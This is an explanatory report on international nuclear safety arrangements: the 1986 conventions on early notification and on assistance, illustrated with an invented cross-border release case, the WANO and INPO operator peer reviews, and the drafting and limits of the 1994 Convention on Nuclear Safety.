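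The helping state may offer its services free or ask for reimbursement. In deciding, it must consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. The state receiving help must exempt the helpers from taxes and from arrest or prosecution for acts in the course of their duties, and must not seize their equipment. It may not sue them over deaths, injuries or damage on its territory during the operation. If a helper is injured or killed, or equipment is lost, the receiving state must pay compensation. These rules on claims do not protect individuals who caused the harm by wilful misconduct.

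The assistance convention lets states opt out of the immunities and the rules on claims, and many did. France, India, Spain, South Korea and Thailand rejected both. China, Austria and Finland would not apply the rules on claims in cases of gross negligence. Japan insisted on its right to charge income tax, and Britain would exempt foreign teams from tax only if their help was free. The United States declared that it would expect payment unless it specified otherwise, and that it would offer other states no more protection than they offered it. A government that wants to send a rescue team therefore has to check which rules apply between it and the host, although the guidelines were meant to spare people such legal work during an emergency.

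### A release near a border

An invented case shows how the two treaties work together. A reactor in Ostria is thirty kilometres from the border with Velland, and the wind is blowing towards Velland at fifteen kilometres an hour. Both countries are parties to both conventions and have not opted out of any provisions.

At two in the morning a storm cuts the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators fail to start. The pumps stop, and decay heat begins to boil away the cooling water. The engineers expect to have a generator running within the hour. A release is not yet likely, so Ostria has no duty to warn anyone, though it may choose to.

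At four o'clock the generators are still not working. The engineers tell the national regulator that pressure is rising in the containment building, and that at about eight they will probably have to vent radioactive steam to stop the building from bursting. They expect the steam to carry enough iodine to contaminate pasture in Velland. Because a release is now likely and could matter to another state, Ostria must notify Velland and the IAEA forthwith. An official who waited for the venting would break the convention, but he could tell himself until the last minute that a generator might still start.

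Ostria's duty officer calls Velland and the IAEA at twenty past four, and the IAEA passes the alert on. By five he has sent the wind forecast, the presumed cause, the planned time of venting and the news that police are evacuating the nearest villages. He leaves out the quantity of iodine because nobody knows it yet. Velland asks for an estimate, and Ostria must answer promptly if it reasonably can. Velland decides for itself how to respond to the warning. It hands out iodine tablets, which work best when taken shortly before the cloud arrives, and tells farmers to bring their cows indoors.

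At six Ostria asks a third country, Marland, for mobile generators and an aircraft that can map radioactivity on the ground. The Assistance Convention requires Marland to reply promptly. Marland keeps its generators because it might need them at home, but offers the aircraft and a crew if Ostria will pay. With that reply, it has met its obligations under the convention. Velland could also ask for help, for example with measuring contamination in milk.

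The engineers vent the steam at eight, and the cloud reaches the border at about ten. The call at twenty past four has given Velland more than five and a half hours of warning.

Marland's aircraft arrives that afternoon by way of Velland, which must try to ease its passage. Ostria decides which districts the crew surveys, and the crew's own leader decides how to fly. On landing, the aircraft wrecks a barn. The farmer's claim goes to Ostria, which cannot recover the money from Marland. If Marland asks, Ostria must decontaminate the aircraft as far as possible before it goes home.

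In the following weeks Velland's dairy farmers pour away their milk. Neither convention gives them a claim against Ostria, since the Assistance Convention's compensation rules cover only the rescue work. Austria's foreign minister, Peter Jankowitsch, raised this gap at the opening of the special session, where he called international law on damage to other countries "very inadequate", according to the summary of his speech in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987).

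Suppose instead that Ostria's officials do not call at four o'clock, because they think the release will be too small to matter abroad. Velland learns of it at ten from its own detectors, when the cloud is already overhead. Velland accuses Ostria of breaking Article 2, and Ostria replies that it made an honest judgement. The two governments must first consult each other. If they cannot settle the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the ICJ.

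### Disputes, penalties and membership

Many governments have opted out of the last step in settling disputes, arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state may declare when it joins that it does not accept them, and other parties are then not bound to accept them in disputes with that state. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all made this declaration, and Britain was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that did not. The Soviet government held that a dispute could go to a court or arbitrator only if every party to it agreed in that particular case. By the end of 1996, more than a third of the 76 parties had opted out in whole or in part.

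Neither convention contains a penalty. A state that conceals an accident faces no fine and keeps its right to ask for help, and no body has the task of ruling that it broke the rules. By contrast, under the 1956 Statute, the IAEA's Board could cut off assistance to a project that broke its safety rules. A government can also leave either convention on a year's notice. The main deterrent to concealment is probably the threat of exposure, which the Soviet Union had already experienced in April 1986, when foreign instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident. That threat is weaker for small releases, which are also the easiest for a government to call insignificant.

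States accepted these modest duties at different speeds. The Soviet Union applied both conventions provisionally from the day it signed them, and it ratified them in December 1986, before any of the other four nuclear-weapon states. The United States ratified in 1988, France in 1989 and Britain in 1990. Belgium, which had several power reactors, signed on the first day but had not ratified either treaty ten years later.

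Iraq and Saudi Arabia declared that joining the conventions did not mean recognising Israel, and Saudi Arabia added that it would have no "involvement with Israel on matters governed by these Conventions". Israel objected that these declarations were political and incompatible with the purpose of the conventions, and promised to treat both countries as they treated it. All three remained parties, so if a release in one threatened another, the warning could still go through the IAEA in Vienna.

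The Early Notification Convention had 136 parties by early 2026, including the World Health Organization and three other international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The Assistance Convention had 128 parties in November 2023, according to the status list in the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Officials from the parties meet regularly to review past activity under the two treaties and plan further work, according to *Conventions on early notification and assistance*, from Luxembourg's Radiation Protection Division. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the notification treaty in 2025, and Uzbekistan opted out of settling disputes through arbitration or the International Court of Justice, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear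 Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

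## Why did the world's nuclear operators open their plants to one another?

The two conventions apply once a reactor is in trouble. They left accident prevention to each government and to the companies and state bodies that ran the plants. In May 1989 these operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends engineers from several countries into a member's plant for about two weeks to look for weaknesses. No treaty required operators to let foreigners, including Cold War opponents, watch their staff at work. They did so largely because they had seen how much an accident at someone else's plant could harm them.

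### What someone else's accident costs

An operator can lose its business because of an accident at another operator's plant. In November 1987 Italians voted in referendums against laws that supported nuclear power, and by 1990 the government had closed all of the country's power reactors, none of which shared Chernobyl's design. An accident can have this effect even where no fallout lands. In 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power, and its parliament then resolved to close every Swedish reactor by 2010, though it later dropped that decision.

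Most of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity, so the owner needs decades of steady operation to repay its loans. Voters can force a plant to close early. Regulators can order expensive changes, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at plants across the country after Three Mile Island, and lenders can demand higher interest. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after the accident, although high costs had already cut orders to almost nothing.

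By 1987, officials were openly saying that East and West shared this problem. When Soviet experts toured American plants that October, Lando Zech, the chairman of the US regulator, told reporters that "our accident is their accident; their accident is our accident", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts Laud U.S. Nuclear Safety*. American operators had reached the same conclusion about one another in 1979.

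### The American forerunner

The accident at Three Mile Island happened partly because a warning never reached its operators. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was undamaged. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not heard about Davis-Besse and made the same mistake, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak.

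The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying the regulator. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The fullest short account of how INPO works is *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter by the Oil Spill Commission, the US body that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and was looking for a model for oil drilling.

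At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest joined only for that inspection and were never from the company that owned the plant. Every autumn INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in private and told them the grade of every site, from one (the best) to five. About 40 per cent of sites got a one, and 10 to 15 per cent a three or four. A chief executive whose plant got a four had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A five would lead to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

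The standard study of INPO's early years is *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, an American scholar of regulation. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before 1979 and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. As the title suggests, he argues that each company's future depended on how the others ran their plants, so each had a reason to care about the others' conduct and a right to complain about it. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to a shared idea of responsible behaviour, mainly through their regard for one another. He argues, against conventional wisdom, that an industry can regulate itself remarkably well in this way.

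But INPO's members also answered to a regulator that could close their plants. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. Early in 1988, with the reactors still idle, INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter, and its two top executives soon left. Peer pressure probably helped to remove them, but only after the government had stopped the plant from earning money. After surveying several industries, the Oil Spill Commission similarly concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

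### The meeting in Moscow

Operators in other countries had nothing like INPO when Chernobyl exploded. Walter Marshall (Lord Marshall of Goring), a physicist who ran the Central Electricity Generating Board, which owned the power stations of England and Wales, did the most to change this. Utility leaders from around the world met in Paris in October 1987 and agreed to form an association. Marshall most needed the Soviet Union to join. Soviet plant managers could not join on their own because the state owned their plants, so he needed the agreement of Nikolai Lukonin. Lukonin headed the atomic energy ministry that Moscow had created after the accident to run its nuclear stations.

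The founding meeting took place in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nearly all of the 150 authorities operating nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign the charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Marshall, who became the first chairman, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The founders wanted faster exchange of information about reactors, a shared database and direct contact between the staff of different plants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They also said they wanted to improve the industry's public image.

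WANO was a club of operators with no formal tie to governments. It set up regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. An operator dealt mainly with its own centre, so a Soviet engineer could report a mishap to colleagues in Moscow, in Russian, instead of to a Western headquarters. By signing the charter, members agreed to share information about safe operation and details of mishaps, according to the Nebraska utility OPPD.

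Members began with exchange visits that involved no evaluation. One early aim was for staff from every Soviet plant to visit a Western plant and for Westerners to visit every Soviet one. WANO achieved this in its first two years, according to *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's lobby group, also says that the manager or chief engineer of every East European plant visited a Western one and received a visit in return. OPPD's Fort Calhoun station received its first Soviet visitors in September 1991, after 18 years of operation.

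The visits continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the summer of 1992, the Edwin Hatch plant in the US state of Georgia exchanged teams with Smolensk, a Russian station with three reactors of the Chernobyl type. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* lists the Americans who went. They ran the plant from day to day, and included the managers of operations, maintenance support and radiation protection. When engineers from Russia's Balakovo station visited San Onofre in California in 1993, a spokesman for the hosts stressed that they were there to exchange technical information and not to evaluate the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Group Visits San Onofre Facility*.

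WANO took a bigger step in 1991, when it started a pilot programme of voluntary peer reviews modelled on INPO's. In 1992 an international team carried out the first review at Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors. Progress was slow at first. In 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40 per cent of its members' sites by the end of the year. Members then set a goal of reviewing every plant in the world by 2005, but didn't reach it until the end of 2009.

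### How a peer review works

In Nuclear Engineering International, Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described a review from the inside. The plant invites the team, and the national regulator takes no part. The team leader must have reached the level of plant manager and have at least ten years in the industry. The team has up to 25 other reviewers, each with at least five years' experience and a post such as shift manager or head of department. It includes foreigners and, where possible, someone from each of the four regional centres.

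About six months before the visit, the plant sends the reviewers its organisation charts, procedures, test schedules, performance figures and analyses of past mishaps, along with its own assessment of its strengths and weaknesses. The team leader and a few others make a preliminary visit. The whole team then trains together for about a week and spends at least ten long working days at the plant.

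Reviewers work in pairs on areas such as operations, maintenance, chemistry, training or fire protection, and the plant assigns a local counterpart in each area to answer their questions. They compare what they see with WANO's *Performance Objectives* (2024), a common standard that WANO presents as valid for every type of reactor and every national culture. Kovynev likens it to a description of an ideal nuclear station. No real station matches it, so reviewers always find shortcomings, and a finding is less of a disgrace than failing to meet a legal minimum would be. The reviewers interview staff and read documents, but they draw their conclusions mainly from watching people work, including control-room crews in a simulator.

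Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), who studied the method for a European project, report in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* that reviewers must write down facts, not opinions, and must never criticise individuals. At daily meetings, the team turns these observations into findings by asking "so what?" about each one. Suppose a reviewer has seen a mechanic lean over an open pump with a torch loose in his shirt pocket. On its own this is trivial, but a torch that falls in could block a valve or damage fuel. If another reviewer has seen workers leave a job without counting their tools, the team can start to form a finding that staff at this plant do not reliably keep loose objects out of open equipment.

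The team calls such a finding an area for improvement and supports it with observations, possible consequences and likely causes. Plant representatives check the facts during the daily meetings, and near the end a senior outsider, the exit representative, tests whether the reviewers agree. The team leader finishes the report in three to five weeks and presents it in person to the station manager and the company's chief executive. A smaller team returns later to see what the plant has done. The usual gap was a year to a year and a half in 2003 and is now two years.

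In the 200th review, at the South Ukraine station in June and July 2003, reviewers found problems that the plant's managers had not expected. The team came from Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, France, Pakistan, Finland and the United States. In its members' magazine, WANO (2003) quoted a deputy director who had been "quite sure" of his plant's fire protection until the reviewers found much to improve. They also criticised industrial safety and the control of loose objects, both of which the managers had thought were in order.

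One of South Ukraine's engineers had served on a review at Balakovo that May and told his colleagues what to expect, so they worked hard to prepare. This spread good habits between plants, but it means reviewers see a plant at its best. Wahlström and his colleagues also reported that many people at host plants regard a review as one more burden.

### Why the reports stay private

WANO gives a review report only to the company that owns the plant and to WANO's regional centres. Reviewers do not talk to journalists, and WANO does not comment. According to Kovynev, this is because reviewers depend on what mechanics and operators tell them, and these people would say less if their words might appear in a newspaper. The IAEA offers a partial comparison. Its teams have reviewed plants at governments' request since 1982, and their results often become public. Wahlström and colleagues write that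 this often leads to "a quite diplomatic report", while WANO's reviews can be more open and so more useful for learning.

INPO uses several pressures in place of fines. It tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if it finds serious problems at a plant, and a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of the only people who fully understand it. A poor grade also costs money because, according to the World Nuclear Association, INPO's ratings directly affect a plant's insurance premiums. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance, underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities. It is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures, so when one member wrecks a reactor, the others help to pay for it. Under American law, every reactor owner in the country must also contribute if an accident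 causes damage outside the plant that exceeds the plant's own liability cover.

WANO has had weaker tools, because it deals with dozens of regulators and legal systems and has no insurer behind it. If a company ignores a review, WANO can send another team, write a special report and finally confront the company's board, but it cannot close a plant or warn the public. It did not grade plants for its first two decades, and Wahlström and his colleagues advised it to avoid anything that looked like a ranking.

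The arrangement relies on managers caring what other managers think of them. This is plausible because reviewers run plants that will be reviewed too, and a manager who has served on a review team finds it harder to dismiss a review. The arrangement is weakest where an owner has no money for repairs. Lack of money was the main difficulty for many plants in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, where a chief executive might accept every finding and still be unable to pay for new fire doors.

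### Does the shared stake explain it?

Because an accident at one plant threatened all the others, operators had good reason to want safer plants elsewhere, but less reason to expose their own faults. An operator would do best if everyone else opened their plants while it kept its own closed, since it would benefit from a safer industry without embarrassment or expense. Some came close to doing so. WANO's members reported several hundred mishaps a year, but certain reactors never reported any. WANO's chairman, Jacques Regaldo, could not tell Nuclear Engineering International until 2013 that there were no more of these "silent units". Private and reciprocal reviews made it easier to take part, because an operator that let others look at its plant learned from theirs and lost little face.

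The explanation also fits the timing poorly. Operators' fortunes were tied together before the disasters of 1979 and 1986, but they organised only after each one. Chernobyl mainly convinced operators outside America of a shared stake that already existed. INPO's example also mattered, because it had shown for several years that companies could inspect one another without being ruined.

Operators could open their plants to one another with little commercial risk because they rarely competed. Most utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies or state-owned. Georgia Power could teach the Russians at Smolensk about maintenance without losing customers to them, whereas the companies that build AI models sell to many of the same customers. The nuclear firms that did compete were those that designed and sold reactors. As late as 2013, the only one of them in WANO, the association that operators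 founded because of Chernobyl, was a French company that also ran a fuel reprocessing plant. WANO's reviews covered how people operated a plant but not its design, although reactor design had been much of the cause of the Chernobyl accident.

Operators began to compete later, when governments started opening their electricity markets in the 1990s. At WANO's general meeting in Berlin in October 2003, participants heard that severe pressure to cut costs was leading some operators to neglect safety culture, and that overconfident operators were becoming less willing to learn from others. Despite this strain, members hosted more reviews each year, perhaps because most still sold their electricity in different countries.

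Soviet operators also wanted Western training and equipment, and Western help grew enormously after Chernobyl. By 1989 Soviet citizens could protest openly, and local opposition was stopping reactor projects. Western operators wanted some influence over the plants that worried them most. Without these different but compatible interests, a shared fear of bad publicity would probably not have brought both sides to Moscow. That fear does seem to have outlasted the other motives. WANO has reviewed Iran's Bushehr plant twice, in 2011 and again some years later with 25 experts covering 12 fields, according to the news agency Trend, although several members' governments were on very bad terms with Iran.

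### The case against secrecy, and the reforms after 2011

Because the reviews are secret, people who live near a plant, or across the border from it, cannot find out whether reviewers thought it badly run. Secrecy also protects a company that ignores its reviewers as much as one that acts on everything they say. The review findings give the critics some support. Wahlström and his colleagues learned that the same observations tended to recur, and that WANO's staff had no clear idea how to deal with this. The researchers suggested that the findings might be too abstract to act on, or that managers might be too busy. Publication might have made it harder for managers to put the work off, but it would also have given them a reason to keep the findings mild.

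Reviewers can also miss things. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though INPO regularly inspected every American plant. The following year Mike Harrison, a manager at Britain's Sizewell B, wrote in WANO's magazine that the more serious recent events had generally happened at plants with long records of good performance, whose managers had come to take success for granted.

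Every commercial plant had hosted a WANO review by the end of 2009, so Japan's Fukushima Daiichi had been reviewed at least once before a tsunami wrecked it in March 2011. According to the summary in Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, said in April that the industry had been overconfident and that WANO had not yet applied the lessons of earlier disasters to reactor design.

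WANO had already asked its members, six days after the tsunami, to check their defences against floods, earthquakes and loss of power. Every commercial reactor in the world answered except those at Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, according to slides by George Felgate, WANO's managing director. The most common gap he listed, with 218 entries, was equipment needed in an earthquake but not certified to survive one. Another 203 entries concerned procedures that operators still had to write, revise or put into use. WANO could evidently get frank answers privately from almost the whole industry within two months. The answers also showed that many weaknesses remained after a full round of peer reviews.

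A commission of 14 senior executives then drew up reforms. Some 600 participants backed them at WANO's general meeting in Shenzhen, China, on 25 October 2011, and members voted for them unanimously, World Nuclear News reported in *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Reviews would now cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents, used fuel storage and some design issues. They would take place every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up halfway through. WANO would also review each company's headquarters, because executives decide on budgets and staffing that a plant manager cannot change. WANO's staff would grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400. WANO insisted that the accident "was not a failure of WANO", but conceded that it had exposed gaps.

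WANO's way of applying pressure also became more like INPO's. Regaldo's *WANO after Fukushima* listed a grade for each plant among the changes meant to make the association more credible, and the World Nuclear Association reported that members who did not comply would face sanctions. More recently, WANO has begun to monitor plants' performance between reviews and assign each plant a category based solely on its results. The category determines how closely WANO works with the plant.

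These reforms did not open the reports to outsiders. In June 2012 Vladimir Asmolov, the Russian who was then WANO's president, told a conference in Russia that WANO should publish its reviews. Regaldo refused the following year, because "people say things differently when they know what they say is public". He also declined to release a review of WANO's own offices, though that review did not depend on plant workers speaking frankly. The reforms therefore addressed the complaint that reviews were too rare and too narrow, but not the complaint that outsiders could not check them.

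There was a middle course between secrecy and full publication. INPO had long shared its most serious concerns with the American regulator without publishing its reports, and chief executives kept attending its meetings. In September 2012 WANO signed an agreement with the IAEA that lets them exchange information and coordinate their reviews. This gives an intergovernmental organisation some access to what operators tell one another, but a country still has no right to read a review of a plant across its border.

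## How do a treaty without inspectors and non-binding standards work?

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), a government that worries about a reactor across its border can question the government in charge of the plant, though it still cannot read the operators' own reviews. Diplomats adopted the convention in Vienna in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. The parties report to one another on how they keep their nuclear power plants safe. No inspectors enforce the convention, and it sets no technical limits. For technical detail, governments turn to the IAEA's safety standards, which they are mostly free to ignore. The standards are older than the convention, and its drafters took most of its content from them.

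### Standards that governments may ignore

The IAEA issued rules on radiation protection and on transporting radioactive material in the early 1960s but had no comprehensive rules for power reactors. By the early 1970s many developing countries were planning to buy their first reactor and had few people who knew how to license one. In 1974 the Agency started the Nuclear Safety Standards (NUSS) programme. Specialists from member states wrote codes of practice on government organisation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance, and over the next decade they added more than fifty guides on how to apply them.

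The Agency now publishes its standards at three levels of detail. The Safety Fundamentals are a short booklet of ten principles, one of which calls for all practical efforts to prevent accidents. The Safety Requirements state what a government or operator "shall" do, for example that a plant must have an emergency power supply in case it loses grid power. The Safety Guides, which use the word "should", explain how to meet the requirements, for example how to arrange the diesel generators so that a single fault cannot disable them all.

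IAEA staff and invited specialists write the first draft of a standard, and a committee of officials, mostly from national regulators, reviews it. Every member state can then comment, usually for 120 days. Next, a commission of senior regulators endorses the text. The Board of Governors then approves fundamentals and requirements, while guides need only the Director General's approval. This can take years, but it means the regulators who will use a standard have often helped write it.

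Under the 1956 Statute, the standards bind only the Agency itself and the projects it assists. Elsewhere they become compulsory when a government copies them into national law. In the conference records in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), Hungary's delegate said his country had based its reactor codes of the late 1970s and its nuclear law of 1980 on the Agency's recommendations and on best international practice. Hungary was then a Soviet ally building Soviet-designed reactors. Blix pointed out at the same conference that a code, unlike a treaty, can take effect without waiting for states to ratify it.

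Lenders and aid programmes can also give the standards force, because a government that needs their money has to accept their terms. Between 2008 and 2010 the European Commission and the IAEA assessed all fifteen of Ukraine's reactors against the Agency's design requirements. In 2013 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, each agreed to lend Ukraine 300 million euros for safety upgrades at those reactors.

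Governments can also invite the IAEA to review a plant. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) of about a dozen specialists, mostly from other countries, spends up to three weeks at the plant and compares what it finds with the standards. It leaves a list of recommendations, and a smaller team returns about eighteen months later to check on progress. By June 1994, Blix reported, such teams had advised the operators of 56 plants in 27 countries. The Agency had also offered reviews of national regulators since 1989. A plant manager may reject a recommendation, but must then defend that decision to the government that asked for the review.

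Blix told the conference that there was perhaps little practical difference between a binding treaty and well-developed recommendations that someone follows up on, but that governments felt more committed to a treaty.

### The argument over binding rules

By 1991 Western governments had learned much more about reactors in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and they were alarmed. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, many of the older Soviet-designed reactors lacked emergency cooling for the core, a structure to contain a release and adequately trained staff. Many were in countries without an effective regulator. In September 1991, at an IAEA conference on the future of nuclear safety, the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention. The conference concluded that national authorities should continue to enforce safety,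 but that "an integrated international approach" was also needed.

Jankowitsch and Flakus describe how the convention was drafted in *International convention on nuclear safety*. Legal and technical experts met seven times in Vienna between May 1992 and February 1994, chaired by Z. Domaratzki of Canada. Ninety experts from 45 countries came to the first meeting, and 123 from 53 countries to the third. The experts agreed at the start to base the main duties on a draft of the Safety Fundamentals. In October 1992 they agreed that the convention should have an "incentive character", meaning that it would rely on reports and review by other parties instead of inspection and sanctions.

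In early 1993 GAO interviewed representatives of 24 states, and 21 of the states opposed both binding technical standards and an international body to enforce them. The opponents included every interviewed state with operating reactors, among them the United States, Russia, France, Japan and China. The other three states wanted binding standards and an international regulator, and two of them also wanted compulsory inspections. None of the three ran nuclear power plants, but all had neighbours that did.

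GAO did not name the three, but Austria, which was in the sample, made the same case at the diplomatic conference in June 1994. Its delegate said Austria would have preferred compulsory minimum technical standards, based on the IAEA's codes, and a regulatory role for the Agency similar to its role in safeguards. Iraq proposed a right to inspect power plants and measures against any state that failed to close an unsafe one. IAEA inspectors had recently dismantled Iraq's secret weapons programme, but Iraq had no nuclear power plants, so the proposed inspections would not have applied to it.

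Opponents of binding rules appealed to sovereignty, and Brazil's delegate wanted the parties to improve safety through education "without mandatory or punitive measures". American officials also told GAO that states would agree only on the lowest common denominator, leaving the treaty less demanding than many national programmes. Officials from two of the three non-nuclear states replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the aim was to bring the problem reactors up to a minimum. That seems a good answer, since an international minimum does not stop any country from demanding more.

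The opponents had a stronger argument when they said that the countries with the worst reactors would stay out of a strict treaty. Stoiber, who directed the international office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the commission in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* (1994) that some nations feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign". A strict treaty would have applied mainly to countries that already met its rules. For the same reason, Stoiber argued against a US Senate resolution that would have banned exports of nuclear power technology to countries that did not abide by the convention.

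The United States apparently also wanted to keep the review in the hands of governments. Some states that rejected binding standards were willing to have the parties judge one another's reports against them. The American delegation opposed even that, arguing that reviewers needed experience of running reactors more than standards. According to Stoiber, it also planned to resist any proposal for the IAEA to check national reports for completeness. Concern for weaker countries does not explain this opposition, because neither measure would have put a poor country in breach on the day it signed.

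Even the deputy director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division told GAO that a convention would be technically flawed if it failed to address the reactors with known deficiencies. Most delegations still thought a weak text was better than none, as the Swiss delegate said openly. The conference adopted the convention without a vote on 17 June 1994, less than three years after Töpfer's proposal. Blix attributed this speed, like that of the two 1986 treaties, to principles that governments had already agreed on.

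### What the parties promised

Under Article 8 of the CNS, each party must have a regulator with enough authority, skill, money and staff to do its job. The government must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, since an official whose ministry wants to sell electricity has a reason to overlook safety problems. Each government judges for itself how much separation is effective. Japan was one of the first parties, yet its regulator remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

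The regulator issues licences, inspects plants, and can suspend or revoke licences. But Article 9 gives "prime responsibility" for safety to the licence holder, the organisation that runs the plant, so the regulator's approval does not excuse the operator if there is an accident.

Article 6 covers plants that already existed when a country joined. The government must review their safety as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the necessary level, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it "may" consider energy needs and the social and economic impact when setting the timing. Turkey's delegate said the authorities should close such plants immediately, whatever the cost. Ukraine, which depended on its reactors and was short of money, wanted to change "may" to "shall", which would have obliged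 every government to consider those factors, but the conference kept "may".

The remaining duties are to provide trained staff and funding throughout a plant's life, assess safety regularly, and keep tested emergency plans. If an accident could affect neighbouring states, the government must give them the information they need for their own emergency planning. It must also consult them before building a new plant and, on request, supply what they need to judge the risk. A neighbouring state can therefore demand an explanation of a proposed reactor, but it cannot veto it.

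Most of these articles oblige a party to take "the appropriate steps", without saying what they are. If parties disagree about what the convention means, they consult each other at one of their meetings. They cannot take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, although parties to the 1986 conventions can unless they have opted out.

The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", although it offers no money or other reward. Sweden's delegate explained that joining commits a state to a process of developing and maintaining a high level of safety. States feel pressure to improve because they will have to explain their plants to experts from other countries every few years, and they benefit from the experts' advice and some credibility with the public. Many governments wanted more tangible help. Brazil, China, India and others proposed adding technical cooperation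 to the treaty's objectives, and got the phrase "where appropriate, safety-related technical co-operation" included. At the closing session Ukraine promised to improve all its plants, but said it would not have the money until its economy had stabilised.

### Why the convention covers only civil plants on land

The convention applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to facilities on the same site that handle its radioactive material. Of the 24 states GAO interviewed, 16 wanted to include other facilities, most often those for radioactive waste. Seven, including the United States, preferred to cover only power plants. The United States argued that these plants posed the greatest risk and that a narrower treaty could be agreed on faster. GAO pointed out that the draft would not apply to a reprocessing plant at a Russian military complex where an accident had occurred that April.

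India objected that the safety convention left out military reactors, as it had objected in 1986 that a warning treaty left out weapons. Its delegate told the conference that a convention should cover all nuclear power plants, "both civil and military". Egypt and Iran made similar arguments. Such a rule would have exposed India's own programme to questions, although the United States and Russia had far more military reactors. The final convention still left them out, and India recorded its view in a declaration when it signed. It ratified the convention in March 2005, according to NTI, an American non-profit.

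Finland suggested a compromise in which each government would unilaterally declare that it applied the convention's principles to all its nuclear activities, including military ones, but would not have to report on them to anyone. Finland pointed to the promises about weapons accidents that the nuclear-weapon states had made in 1986, and argued that refusing to make such a declaration would reveal a weak safety culture. The final text left this out, though Finland and Sweden announced that they would apply the principles to their other civil facilities. Governments also agreed in the preamble to begin work promptly on a separate waste convention, which they adopted in 1997.

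The words "land-based" have since caused a difficulty over civilian reactors at sea. Russia has operated a floating nuclear power plant in the Arctic since 2020, and several companies are developing reactors for ships and barges. In April 2026 the parties agreed that they needed to discuss which types of reactor the convention should cover, according to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They left it to the officers of the 2026 meeting to consider how to put the matter on the agenda.

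### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 reopened the argument over binding rules. NTI reports that by May Russia was calling for the IAEA's standards to become mandatory. Russia's representative had opposed this in 1993. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, proposed more frequent expert reviews of plants. In September governments approved an action plan that encouraged every country with nuclear power plants to host a review, but kept the reviews voluntary.

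Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would make designers aim to prevent accidents, limit their effects, and avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The contentious part was that these aims would also guide improvements at existing plants. A designer can include a basin for catching molten fuel under a new reactor, but an owner can hardly add one under a reactor that has run for thirty years. The amendment would not have required owners to rebuild old plants to new designs, but it would have given critics a stricter legal standard for judging them.

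A disputed amendment could go to a diplomatic conference only if at least two thirds of the parties voting supported sending it there, and the proposal cleared that step in 2014. On 9 February 2015 some 72 countries met in Vienna to consider it but could not reach a consensus. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* quotes the head of the Swiss regulator, Hans Wanner, as saying that "too many countries" could not have ratified the amendment "for domestic reasons". The United States had been among the opponents.

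Even if the amendment had passed, it would have come into force only after three quarters of the parties had ratified it, and only for the parties that ratified it. The parties would probably have spent years under two versions of the treaty, and the governments with the most to improve could have stayed with the old one.

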